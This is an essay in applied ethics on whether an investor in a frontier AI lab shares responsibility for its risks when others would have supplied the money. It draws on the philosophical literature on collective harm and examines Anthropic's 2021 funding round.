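# Does an investor in a frontier AI lab share in the risk if the money would have come anyway?

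## The claim that the money would have come anyway

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training and running these models is expensive, and the labs raise much of the money from investors. Some of those investors believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. When critics ask why they fund it, they can answer that the lab would have found the money elsewhere, so their investment changed nothing.

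This defence, the replaceability claim, holds that if this investor had stayed out, others would have supplied the money and the outcome would have been the same. But the outcome could differ even if others had supplied the money, because a substitute may invest later, pay a lower price, or want different things from the management.

### How a lab raises money

A private company raises money in funding rounds, selling new shares over a set period to several investors, usually on the same terms. The letters in names such as Series A and Series H give the order of the rounds. The company sets a target, say $10 billion, and looks for a lead investor, who negotiates the share price, puts in a large sum and often takes a seat on the board. The share price implies a value for the whole company. If a lab is valued at $90 billion before the money arrives, investors who pay $10 billion for new shares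 end up with a tenth of it. Other investors then decide whether to join on those terms. Many hold shares from earlier rounds and have a right to buy enough new ones to keep their percentage. The round closes when the parties sign and the money moves, though a large round may close in several stages, months apart.

A round is oversubscribed when investors offer more money than the company asked for. The company can turn some of them away, cut the amount that each may buy, raise the price or enlarge the round. Turning investors away or cutting their amounts leaves people waiting to take any place that opens up, but nobody is left waiting if the company enlarges the round until it has taken every offer.

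A lab can replace an investor's money without finding another investor. It can borrow, spend its revenue or put off other spending. It can also hold another funding round half a year later, but the field moves so fast that the delay would itself be a difference in outcome.

An investor can also buy existing shares from an employee or an earlier backer, in which case the seller gets the money and the lab gets none. In May 2026 Anthropic cracked down on such trades in its own shares. *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) described investors who had spent two years trying to buy any piece of the company and now had reason to doubt what they owned. Buying from an existing holder may still help a lab indirectly, because strong demand raises the price at which the lab can sell new shares and the value of the shares it pays its staff. But this effect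 is weaker than that of funding the lab directly, and for a rich company it may be very weak. A commenter in the forum thread *Ethical AI investments?* could not see how buying or holding Google's stock would speed up its AI research, since Google probably already spends as much as it can spend well and lacks talent more than cash. That reasoning does not apply to a lab that raises money because it is short of funds for computing.

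### Three claims in one

"It would have happened anyway" can mean at least three things when an investor says it:

- Someone else would have invested in my place.
- My sum is too small to matter.
- The lab's rivals would have built the same thing.

Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. The lead investor in a small early round can hardly say its investment was too small to matter, but may be right that another fund would have invested instead. Someone who buys a few shares at a public offering can say their purchase was too small to matter without knowing anything about the other buyers. The claim about rivals could be true even if the lab would have gone bankrupt without this investor.

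*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 paper by Jonathan Glover, examines the excuse that someone else would do the same thing anyway. His leading example is a scientist who takes a job in chemical and biological weapons research. The scientist admits that the country would be better off without such research but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover mentions a similar defence of British arms sales to South Africa. He observes that if the argument is good, it excuses almost any wrong, even working as a hired killer, since someone else will always take the job. Few people take the excuse seriously in that case, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences.

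Glover then distinguishes the excuse that my act makes only an insignificant difference from the excuse that it makes no difference at all. The second excuse has two versions. In one, someone else will do it if I do not. In the other, one person cannot change anything, as people say of a single vote. The first two claims on the list above match his "insignificant" and "someone else" excuses. The claim about rivals is also the "someone else" excuse, applied to the company instead of the investor.

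According to the course notes *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021), Glover defends the consequentialist view that an act which makes no difference is not wrong, but argues that such acts are rarer than they look because people overlook side effects. The weapons scientist who refuses is free to do something more useful. Refusing on principle may also shift colleagues' opinions a little, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. An investor's refusal could have similar effects. If a respected backer declines in public, others may hesitate to invest, or the lab may find it harder to recruit. A count of dollars leaves out these effects, which is one reason why "others would have supplied the money" is a weaker claim than "the outcome would have been the same".

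Later writers took their framing of the problem from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Its third chapter, on what Parfit calls five mistakes in moral mathematics, attacks the belief that no single act makes a difference when very many people are involved. One mistake is to ignore very small chances of very large effects. Another is to suppose that if an act is wrong because of its effects, the only relevant effects are those of that act alone. The two replies to the replaceability claim build on Parfit's corrections of these two mistakes.

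Much of the debate after Parfit concerned small effects. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, responds to Parfit's chapter and argues that in the standard cases, such as pollution from thousands of factories, each act does make a difference. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), a blog post about Kagan's paper, identifies two kinds of case in it: acts that might trigger a large effect, and acts whose effects are too slight to perceive. A comment below the post adds Glover's cases of substitution as a third kind. These need separate treatment, which Venkatesh (2023) gives them in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*. He calls them cases of pre-emption, in which another person will act with equivalent consequences if the first does not. The act may have a large effect, so showing that small effects count doesn't help. He thinks writers on climate change have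 blurred this distinction, and that their critics have therefore dismissed the argument from pre-emption without answering it.

Venkatesh also draws a parallel to the claim about rivals from the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of the global clothing industry. In that account, a manufacturer that improved working conditions would lose its business to a harsher competitor, so the harm would continue whatever any one firm did. Whether AI development works like that is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by lab and by year.

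### Terms and symbols

The expected difference, E, is the harm that a contribution would add in each possible case, weighted by the probability of that case and summed. If h₁ is the added harm in the first case and p₁ the probability of that case, and so on through n cases, then

E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Parfit uses the simplest version, which multiplies the possible benefit by the chance that the act will produce it. Venkatesh illustrates the idea with a gun that has one loaded chamber among several. Pulling the trigger will probably hurt nobody, but the chance that it will hurt someone is enough to make it wrong.

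A threshold is a level of total contributions at which the outcome changes in one step, such as the minimum a lab needs to build its next data centre. A contribution is pivotal if the total would not have reached the threshold without it.

The replacement rate, r, is the fraction of a withheld contribution that other sources would make up. If an investor withholds a sum c, the lab ends up short by (1 − r) × c, which is nothing when r = 1 and the whole sum when r = 0. Venkatesh places personal carbon emissions between these extremes. Because other people will burn some of the fuel that one person saves, cutting one's emissions by a tonne probably cuts the total by less than a tonne. The philosopher John Broome estimated the expected harm of a drive in an SUV at $1, and Venkatesh argues that replacement lowers this figure, though probably not to zero.

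The round effect, D, is the change in expected catastrophic harm if the whole round goes ahead rather than not:

D = (expected harm with the round) − (expected harm without it)

Suppose that a lab must raise $10 billion or abandon the round, and that one investor offers $2 billion of it. If she stays out, there is a 95% chance that others supply all $2 billion and a 5% chance that they supply none:

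E = (0.95 × 0) + (0.05 × D) = 0.05D

These figures are illustrative assumptions, and the calculation is not from a published source. Her contribution has a 5% chance of being pivotal, so its expected difference is a twentieth of the round effect. The average replacement rate is 95%, but the same rate is compatible with a much larger expected difference. If others were certain to supply $1.9 billion and no more, the rate would still be 95%, but the lab would be certain to miss its minimum and E would equal D. An investor who says that "most of it" would have come from elsewhere therefore leaves out the key fact, which is what the lab would have done about the rest.

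D is easy to overstate. It is the difference in expected catastrophic harm between going ahead with the round and not doing so, rather than the lab's total risk. Without the round, the lab still has its staff, its models, its revenue and whatever remains of earlier money, and its competitors carry on. Suppose, again with invented figures, that expected catastrophic harm from AI is 100 units if the round goes ahead and 98 if it does not. Then D is 2. The harm that the world would avoid if the lab had never existed might be 15, but the formula does not use that number, and a critic who multiplies it by the investor's 5% gets a result more than seven times too high. D can also be negative, if the lab makes the whole field safer than it would otherwise be. Because D covers only catastrophic harm, an investor deciding whether to invest, all things considered, must also weigh the expected benefits.

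In these terms, "someone else would have invested" means r is 1, or near enough to 1 that the lab would close the remaining gap. "My sum is too small" means the chance of being pivotal is negligible. "The rivals would have built the same thing" means D is close to zero. The evidence for the first claim is who was waiting to get into the round, for the second how much slack the lab had in its budget, and for the third how far behind the competitors were. An estimate should count substitute money only once. A loan that fills the gap left by a single investor belongs in r, while a loan the lab would take out if the entire round collapsed makes D smaller.

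### Two replies

The expected-difference reply accepts that an act matters only through what it changes, but holds that the investor does not know the investment changes nothing. There is some chance that nobody else would have stepped in, or that the substitute would have come too late or with too little, and if the stakes are large enough, even a small chance of affecting them is worth taking seriously. But Venkatesh shows that if someone else is sure to take a weapons job, taking it makes no expected difference, however terrible the weapons are. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how sure the investor can be that enough money would have come in time from elsewhere, which varies a great deal from round to round.

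Defenders of the fair-share view reject the standard. They hold each contributor to a collective harm answerable for part of it, whether or not the contribution was decisive, and usually measure that part in proportion to the money put in or the stake held. Parfit partly supports them, arguing that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. But he doesn't say there how much of the harm falls to each person, and he uses a case about rescuing trapped miners to reject dividing joint results into shares as a guide to action. Defenders of shares therefore need a separate argument that someone whose act is wrong as part of a set is answerable for a specific fraction of the harm, such as a fifth.

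The two replies can differ widely for the investor with $2 billion in a $10 billion round. Her pro-rata share is 20% of D, but her expected difference is 5% of D on the assumptions above. Her expected difference falls to zero if replacement is certain and rises to all of D if nobody else would have paid, while her share stays at 20%. Unlike shares, expected differences need not add up to D. If five investors put in $2 billion each and none is replaceable, each makes a difference of D, for a total of 5D.

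Kagan dismisses shares because of this mismatch. He considers the proposal that each of n polluters is answerable for 1/n of the damage, and objects that such a share "has no particular connection at all to the actual results" of one person's act. He is right that shares don't measure what an act changes, but his objection leaves open whether a person can be answerable for something her act did not change. In court and in ordinary morality, people are sometimes held answerable in this way. For example, if two people shoot a man at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet, they do not both go free.

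Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, separates forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what people are obliged to do, from backward-looking responsibility, which concerns praise and blame for what they did. The two replies roughly match this distinction. An investor considering an offer wants to know what her money would change, while someone looking at the list of shareholders after a disaster wants to know who has to answer for it. But Parfit's principle about sets of acts can also apply in advance, by implying that a person ought not to join. Under a useful test that Hindriks gives, an act contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary element of some set of acts that is sufficient for that outcome. An investor whose money went into the round can therefore be a contributor even if ten others were waiting, so long as her money was needed to complete some sufficient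 set. The ten others did not contribute, because they gave nothing.

The claim about rivals is awkward for both replies, because if D is zero, the expected difference and a 20% share of D are both zero. But D itself measures the difference that the whole round makes. Someone who holds that an investor cannot escape responsibility by pointing to other investors therefore needs a reason to let the lab escape it by pointing to other labs. The alternative is to treat the labs and their backers as a single group and divide the harm they cause together. That keeps the fair-share reply consistent, but the total to divide is much larger and it is much harder to establish who belongs to the group.

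## Buying a chicken and casting a vote: how a small chance of a large effect is counted

The expected-difference reply comes from a debate about eating meat. A shopper can say that the chicken on the shelf is already dead and that no farm will notice whether she buys it. The philosopher Peter Singer replied in 1980 that farms must eventually respond to falling demand, even if only in large steps, and that nobody knows which vegetarian will trigger the next one. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes Singer's example figures. If one vegetarian in 10,000 makes the difference that saves 100,000 birds, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving them, and a utilitarian should value that chance as highly as the certainty of saving ten.

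Alastair Norcross gave a fuller version in 2004. He supposed that 250 million Americans each eat 25 chickens a year, and that the industry breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year only when 10,000 people give up chicken. One person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, so the expected number spared is 25, the same number she would have eaten. The threshold of 10,000 was a guess, but Norcross thought its true value unimportant, because a larger threshold is less likely to depend on any one person but spares proportionately more birds. He allowed an exception for the case where it is certain that fewer than 10,000 people will ever give up chicken, since nobody who gives it up then has any chance of making a difference.

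### The butcher's order

Kagan works the argument through for a single shop. Chickens come in crates of 25, and the butcher orders another crate each time he has sold 25. It makes no difference to him whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23. The sale that completes a set of 25 triggers the order, and the farm raises and kills another 25 birds. A customer who does not know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering it:

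E = (1/25 × 25 deaths) + (24/25 × 0 deaths) = 1 death

The result does not depend on the number 25. If the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, one purchase has a 1/T chance of triggering an order that causes T deaths, so the expected difference is still one death. The butcher need not count exactly, but his orders must roughly match his sales, or he would run out of chickens or fill the shop with rotting ones. The argument depends heavily on this match. If a wasteful butcher ordered 40 chickens after every 25 sales, the expected difference from one purchase would rise to 1.6 deaths.

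Kagan also gives a general formula for n buyers who together cause a harm of size B and enjoy a total benefit g. For a buyer with a 1 in n chance of triggering the whole harm, the expected net effect of buying is g/n − B/n, which is negative whenever the practice as a whole does more harm than good. B/n equals the equal share that Kagan refuses to count, but he derives it from a probability, so he can use it only where that probability is 1/n.

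Kagan points out that a purchase makes a difference when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, not only when the buyer is the 25th customer. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken today, the butcher orders a crate, and he would not have done so if any one of them had walked past. Each of the 25 therefore makes a difference of 25 deaths. If 67 people buy, none of them makes a difference, because the butcher orders two crates whether he sells 66 or 67. This is true even of the customer who bought the 50th chicken, because the next customer would have triggered the second crate in her place. With no information about the total, the chance that it is an exact multiple of 25 is 1 in 25, so the expected difference is still one death.

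On a day with exactly 25 sales, each buyer makes a difference of 25 deaths. These differences add up to 625 deaths, although the order kills only 25 birds. On a day with 67 sales, no single buyer makes a difference, although the orders kill 50 birds. The sum of the individual differences matches the real harm only on average, over all the sales totals the day might have had.

The argument therefore depends on what the customer knows. Kagan imagines a customer who is given proof that the butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that other people will buy exactly 66 chickens today. He accepts that her purchase then does no expected harm, leaving aside any influence on other shoppers. Theron Pummer states the same condition in a Practical Ethics blog post, *Vagueness and Making a Difference*. He thinks buyers almost always meet it, because they hardly ever know how close they are to the triggering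 purchase.

The argument holds even if a customer knows a good deal about the day's sales, so long as her uncertainty covers whole cycles of the butcher's orders. Suppose she thinks that the others will buy between 50 and 149 chickens, with every total equally likely. Four of these hundred totals (74, 99, 124 and 149) would leave her completing a set, so her chance is still 1 in 25 and her expected difference is still one death. If she learns that the others will buy between 60 and 69, her expected difference falls to zero. If she learns that they will buy between 70 and 79, one total in ten would leave her completing a set, and her expected difference rises to 2.5 deaths.

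### One threshold instead of many

An election has a single threshold, and nothing guarantees that the count will end up anywhere near it. Suppose that 100 people may each join some project, and that a harm of size H follows if at least 50 do. One of them is pivotal if exactly 49 of the other 99 join. If each of the others joins with probability p, independently of the rest, then

chance of being pivotal = C(99, 49) × p⁴⁹ × (1 − p)⁵⁰

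where C(99, 49) is the number of ways of choosing 49 people out of 99, about 5 × 10²⁸. The formula is the standard one for independent choices, but the figures are illustrative and the calculations below are not from a published source.

The chance that exactly 49 of the other 99 join is about 8% at p = 0.5 and about 3 in 10²⁴ at p = 0.9. At p = 0.9 we would expect about 89 to join, give or take three, so a total of 49 is almost impossible.

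If the joining rate is wholly unknown, so that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance is the average of the formula over all those values:

∫₀¹ C(99, 49) p⁴⁹ (1 − p)⁵⁰ dp = [99! / (49! × 50!)] × [49! × 50! / 100!] = 1/100

We can show this without calculus by drawing 100 random numbers between 0 and 1, one for the joining rate and one for each of the other 99 people. A person joins if his number is below the rate, so the number who join depends only on where the rate ranks among the 100 numbers. Each rank is equally likely, so each total from 0 to 99 has a probability of 1 in 100, and a threshold of 10 or 90 gives the same answer as a threshold of 50.

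| What she knows about the others | Chance of being pivotal | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| Each joins with probability 0.5 | 8% | 0.08 × H |
| Each joins with probability 0.6 | 0.9% | 0.009 × H |
| Each joins with probability 0.9 | 3 in 10²⁴ | practically zero |
| Joining rate wholly unknown | exactly 1% | 0.01 × H |

When the harm occurs, between 50 and 100 people have joined, so an equal share for each is between 1% and 2% of H. The expected difference one person makes can be several times that share or almost zero. The group and the threshold are the same in every row, and only the knowledge about the other people changes. The size of the group therefore isn't enough to establish a 1 in 100 chance, which is the figure for someone who has no idea what the others will do.

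The figure of 3 in 10²⁴ is also less reliable than it looks, because it assumes complete certainty about the joining rate. If someone is 99% sure that the rate is 0.9 and otherwise has no idea what it is, her chance of being pivotal is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and practically all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. The formula also assumes that people decide independently. A scandal late in a campaign moves thousands of voters together, so it can easily produce totals that would be almost impossible if they chose independently. When a calculation gives an astronomically small chance of being pivotal, someone has usually trusted a model too much.

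### Buffers

Budolfson thinks that buyers in real supply chains often resemble Kagan's customer after the phone call. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. He sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If Richard sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase of 5,000 shirts to cause one extra shirt in expectation.

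A customer who knows Richard's sales record also knows that her chance is far smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that monthly sales follow a normal curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which is generous given his record. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about 1 in 80 billion, and one purchase adds less than a ten-millionth of a shirt on average. Budolfson claims only that the expected effect is essentially zero.

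He distinguishes this expected effect from the average effect, which is each purchase's equal share of the combined effect of all the purchases. He objects that Singer, Norcross and Kagan treat the two as equal without asking what buyers know about the supply chain. A buffer is anything in the chain that makes production less sensitive to individual purchases, such as Richard's unsold stock.

Budolfson, quoted in Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, also argues that even if one purchase raised the price producers get for cattle by a cent, the number of animals would hardly change, because many ranchers raise as many as their budget allows and feed them less when prices fall. On this view, buffers can reduce both the chance of a step and its size.

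Budolfson adds a case that does not depend on how the meat trade works. Factory farmers could deliberately breed more animals and waste more meat until no single purchase could affect production. On a consequentialist count, treating animals worse would then have made the farmers' chickens permissible to buy. Anyone who can arrange enough spare capacity to make each contribution redundant could do the same.

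Hedden answers that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them, so a purchase is less likely to cross one but has a larger effect if it does. He also thinks that Budolfson's ranchers behave as described only in the short run. A year of lower profits keeps some newcomers out of the business and leads some ranchers to switch, for instance to raising sheep for wool. Finally, the T-shirt buyer knows the monthly sales and the rule for printing more. A supermarket shopper has no such information, and Hedden doubts that even experts could say where the long-run thresholds for chicken lie. He adds that a purchase can be wrong even if its expected effect is less than one chicken. If a bird's suffering outweighs the extra pleasure of 100 chicken meals, an expected effect of a hundredth of a bird is enough.

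The appeal to ignorance has a gap, which Hedden points out in a footnote. A buyer may not know how many shirts Richard sells or where his threshold is, but may know that he keeps a large reserve so that sales never come near it. She then knows that the two numbers are far apart without knowing either. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in the meat trade, where many producers act independently and none controls world output. That seems right for chickens, but where a single planner deliberately keeps a reserve, a buyer who knows this cannot assume a 1 in T chance just because she doesn't know the figures.

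Budolfson's argument also requires other people's behaviour to be predictable. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post about a survey article by the philosopher Julia Nefsky, gives a reason to doubt this when a social movement is urging people to change. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons can hardly be sure how many of her fellow citizens are considering the same.

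A companion post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), compares the number of people it would take to breach a buffer with the number who would change their behaviour if morality required it. If too few are willing, they could change nothing even by acting together, so it is no flaw in a moral theory that it excuses each of them. If enough are willing, the post concludes, nobody has special reason to be confident that the buffer will hold. This second conclusion doesn't follow from willingness alone. Five thousand people might be willing to buy Richard's shirts if given a good reason, but if nobody has given them one, sales will stay near 15,000 and a customer may know it.

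Voters know much more about one another than shoppers do. As Hedden observes, opinion polls show a voter roughly how far the race is from the threshold, so in a one-sided election consequentialism may not require her to vote. That reasoning does not apply to close elections. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) cites an estimate of about 1 in 60 million for the chance that one vote in an arbitrary state decides a US presidential election. More than 120 million people vote in these elections, so the chance is at least twice one divided by the number of voters.

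A voter must also consider that she may be backing the worse candidate. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* treats this as a separate doubt, because it would be just as strong if her vote were certain to decide the result.

### One steer, 4,560 burgers

Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, object that the usual examples are too simple to support any verdict about real purchases. They adapt Norcross's story about a chemical that makes chocolate delicious but comes only from tortured puppies. The manager of one restaurant tortures and kills a puppy after every 10 orders of chocolate mousse, and the manager of another does so after every 100,000. A diner who counts expected harm should refuse the mousse at the first restaurant if the puppy's suffering outweighs 10 times the extra pleasure she would get from eating the mousse instead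 of a vegan chocolate bar. At the second restaurant, the suffering would have to outweigh 100,000 times that extra pleasure.

Aylsworth and Pham say nobody knows which restaurant is more like a real shop. They also think refusing the mousse at the second would take more risk aversion than people normally expect of themselves. By their figures, an average American driver has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in the next month.

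Aylsworth and Pham model a hamburger chain that slaughters its own cattle and rounds its order up to a whole number of animals. An average steer yields 570 pounds of beef, enough for 4,560 two-ounce burgers. If Jack, a regular customer, skips one burger, he has a chance of about 1 in 4,560 of sparing a steer, or somewhat more if the chain wastes meat. The number of other customers hardly affects this chance. A chicken feeds only two or three people, so if Jack ate a chicken sandwich every week instead, giving it up would spare a bird about every other week. By this reckoning, a consequentialist should urge people to switch from chicken to beef, and a growth hormone that raised a steer's yield to 600 pounds would make each burger slightly less objectionable. Aylsworth and Pham conclude that expected value cannot support a general rule for or against eating meat.

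Aylsworth and Pham are right that the threshold argument yields no such rule. But in the model, Jack's expected difference is the same as an equal share. It is 1/4,560 of a steer, which is the amount of steer in the burger. That share is small, but small shares add up. They say that even if Jack eats a burger every Friday for thirty years, he is highly unlikely ever to make a difference to a single steer. That is 1,560 burgers, or about a third of a steer. If each week is an independent chance, their figure gives him a probability of about 29% of affecting at least one animal.

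Counting a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death as a hundred-thousandth of a death is risk-neutral, so the charge of risk aversion is also mistaken. A risk-averse person would give that chance more weight.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* suggests a further test: whether the verdict on each person conflicts with the verdict on the group. A consequentialist has to approve of both the whole practice and each order if the extra pleasure of 100,000 diners outweighs the suffering of one puppy, and condemn both if it doesn't. Many readers will think it wrong to torture a puppy for 100,000 desserts, but they are objecting to adding up small pleasures against a great suffering, and they would still object if a single diner had ordered all 100,000.

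### Taking part without making a difference

All of this assumes that a person's reason to act depends on the chance of making a difference. Nye and colleagues defend the assumption by looking at how people choose between causes. They argue that an account of collective action should explain why it is better to canvass in a close election than to argue with strangers online, and that it can do so only if the strength of a reason to contribute is proportional to the expected benefit.

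In one of their cases, taken from Nefsky, three people try to feed starving hikers from a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. The first has $5, the second $10 and the third only a quarter. The $15 buys three bars, and the quarter adds nothing. If the third person had a dollar, it would buy a fourth bar. Her reason to contribute is close to nothing at 25, 50 or 75 cents but strong at a dollar. A pro-rata share would credit the useless quarter with 1/61 of the food.

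Nefsky holds that a person can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, provided the outcome could still fail for lack of such help. Nye and colleagues test this view with the example of a worker who can help to unionise either of two shifts. The day shift needs three organisers. There is a 50% chance that the state will pass a childcare bill. If it does, three people on that shift will volunteer, and otherwise none will. The worker's help would be useless on that shift, because there will be either enough organisers without her or too few even with her. The night shift needs four organisers, and she has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join her.

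Whichever shift she chooses has a 50% chance of success. She would be one of four organisers if it succeeds, and it might fail for lack of organisers. Nefsky's criteria, as Nye and colleagues interpret them, therefore give her no reason to prefer the night shift, although it is the only shift on which she could change anything.

This is a good argument about where to put one's effort, but it does not settle who is responsible afterwards. Nye and colleagues concede that intuitions about responsibility after the fact may be divided between how much the outcome depended on a person's act and the act's part in a set of causes that were together enough to produce it. Hindriks's test for contributing uses the second criterion.

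Nye and colleagues refer readers to other philosophers, including Hedden, for answers to the objection that the chances are too small. They also consider closed cases, in which the outcome seems certain whatever one person does. Following Norcross, they hold that nobody can ever be certain in practice that a case is closed, but they accept that reasons to contribute are much weaker when a case is very probably closed.

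An example in Aylsworth and Pham shows how large the remaining difference is. Jack and Jill can each kill the same animal, and its death is a harm of size h. If Jill thinks there is a probability q that Jack will kill it if she does not, then killing it makes an expected difference of (1 − q) × h. The same reasoning applied to the investor whose $2 billion others would probably have supplied. At q = 0.5 the expected difference is half the harm, an equal share between the two of them, but at q = 0.999999 it is a millionth. Because nobody can be certain, Jill's expected difference stays above zero, but this does not show that it is large enough to matter.

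### When the expected difference equals an equal share

Hedden accepts the threshold argument's verdict in most real cases, but he rejects both of its premises as general claims. The first premise is that wherever there is a threshold, harmful participation has a worse expected value than staying out. As a counterexample, he imagines infinitely many people, each with a switch. If finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. No single switch can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so nobody has any chance of making things worse. The case has little bearing on finite groups, and Hedden doubts that people have a settled view that flipping the switch is wrong.

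The second premise is that every collective harm has a threshold at which one more act makes the outcome worse. Hedden's objection relies on parity. Two things are on a par when neither is better than the other but they are not exactly equal. For example, a job in philosophy may be neither better nor worse than a job in journalism, and still not be better after a $100 raise. If the two jobs were exactly equal, the raise would make the philosophy job better.

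To build a harm out of such comparisons, Hedden wires a row of switches to a victim. Each switch makes the pain slightly more intense and also changes its kind, from throbbing to burning or back again. Each state is on a par with the one before it, so no single flip makes things worse, but the last state is far worse than the first. He thinks that climate change may be like this, because a small rise in emissions harms some people and benefits others. (Whether effects too slight to notice can count as harm is a separate question.)

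Hedden shows that consequentialism can still imply that flipping a switch is wrong if every number of other people flipping is equally likely. With n people in all, flipping and not flipping give the same 1/n chance of each intermediate state, so those states cancel out. The only difference is that flipping brings a 1/n chance of the worst state, while not flipping brings a 1/n chance of the best. His verdict relies on Prospectism, a decision rule that permits an act only if there is some way of filling in the missing comparisons on which no alternative has a higher expected value. Schoenfield's rival principle would permit flipping because the person knows that her flip will not make things worse.

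Where the harm can be measured, the same cancellation gives a general result. Let hₖ be the harm when k people act, and let qⱼ be the probability that j of the others act. The expected difference of one more act is

E = q₀(h₁ − h₀) + q₁(h₂ − h₁) + … + qₙ₋₁(hₙ − hₙ₋₁)

If every q equals 1/n, all the terms except the first and last levels of harm cancel:

E = (hₙ − h₀) / n

This is the total harm divided by the number of people who might have acted. The result is the same whether the harm comes at a single threshold, with each crate of 25, or gradually. A customer at the butcher's does not need to assume that every total is equally likely. The butcher's thresholds recur at regular intervals, so she only needs to have no idea where in the cycle the day's sales will end.

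The expected difference is more than an equal share when the likely totals are just below a threshold, as in a close election, and less when the likely totals are far from a threshold, as with Richard's T-shirts. Both gaps are more extreme in larger groups. Suppose there are 10,000 people and the threshold is 5,000. If the joining rate is known to be 50%, one person's chance of being pivotal is about 0.8%, which is 80 times an equal share. If the rate is known to be 60%, the chance is below 1 in 10⁹⁰.

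## Anthropic's first round in 2021: when another investor would have stepped in

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, who had led the work on the language model GPT-3, left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to start Anthropic. In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced a Series A of $124 million to pay for research on large AI systems. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long regarded AI as a threat to humanity, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

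In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Tallinn recalled having doubts from the start. He thought a lab focused on safety was a great thing, but that founding one was also "proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the whole field. He invested anyway, hoping his money would replace money from people who did not care about the danger.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, was also invited to invest in Anthropic's first round, and refused. He did not want to signal that starting another lab was a good idea, or that its founders were careful enough. He had formed his opinion of Amodei's views on safety from a private document that Amodei circulated. As Dai remembers it, people like him would have invested through a separate company, whose manager would have cast all their votes. He also feared that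 owning part of Anthropic would bias what he thought and said about it.

A venture fund could have replaced Dai's money, but its investment would not have shown worried engineers that a well-known critic of AI development trusted Anthropic. So his refusal can make sense even if Anthropic would have raised the same amount without him.

### How certain was a replacement?

In 2025 Tallinn defended his investment in an online exchange with a critic of Anthropic. The critic thought the company would have been harder to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn answered that the founders would certainly have raised an equivalent sum, perhaps at a better valuation. He thought venture funds would otherwise most likely have backed Anthropic from the start, as they had backed several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. The founders looked elsewhere, he said, because they did not want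 the funds' pursuit of profit to shape their early strategy. The critic largely conceded this point, agreeing that venture funds were probably interested enough in 2021 to supply a few hundred million dollars.

Two accounts published in 2026 make the concession look premature. According to Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026), venture capitalists "weren't sold" on Anthropic in 2021, when it had no product or revenue and wanted hundreds of millions of dollars. Daniela Amodei told the magazine that investors did not yet find AI exciting. According to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), an interview with an early backer, 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned the company down.

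These refusals don't prove Tallinn wrong, because a round needs only one new lead. If each further fund had a 1 in 22 chance of agreeing to lead, independently of the others, the founders would have had to approach 65 more to be 95% sure of finding one. (This calculation is illustrative and not from a published source.) The estimate is probably too generous to Tallinn, since investors who reject a company for the same reason do not decide independently. If most of them did not understand what GPT-3 was, the next 65 might not have understood it either. On the other hand, founders who wanted to avoid venture money may not have tried hard to get it, and could have offered better terms if they had become desperate.

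Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, an automated summary of the Midha interview, adds that the founders had hoped for $500 million and settled for about $100 million. The summary is unreliable, since it lists Amazon, which invested in 2023, among the backers of this first round. But if the figures are roughly right, not many other investors were waiting to join the round.

All the witnesses have an interest in their version. Tallinn has less to answer for if others would have invested, while early backers look more farsighted if everyone else said no. A signed offer from another investor to lead the round on similar terms, or a list of the people Anthropic turned away and the sums they had offered, would be much better evidence for "certainly" than anyone's recollection. Tallinn cited neither in the exchange, though he may have known of interested funds.

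Schmidt's investment is some evidence that another investor would have stepped in. He told the newsletter Big Technology that an investor at this stage has "essentially no data" and must decide on the people. He thought Amodei was a brilliant scientist and expected a very interesting research lab. His reasons did not depend on a worry about catastrophe, so money was available from outside the group that shared Tallinn's concerns. But Schmidt already knew Amodei socially, and joining a round does not show that he would have led one.

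Anthropic later raised billions easily, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks. Investors in 2023 could see a working chatbot that the early money had helped to build, so their enthusiasm shows that the early money was replaceable only if Anthropic would have reached 2023 in the same condition without it. The success of other companies founded by former OpenAI staff is similarly weak evidence if they raised their money after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when investors' view of AI changed.

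### What the remaining doubt is worth

If "certainly" meant 95% sure, Tallinn's expected difference was 5% of D, the same as for the investor with $2 billion in the earlier example. If the refusals that Midha describes lower the confidence in a replacement to 80%, it rises to 20% of D, four times as much.

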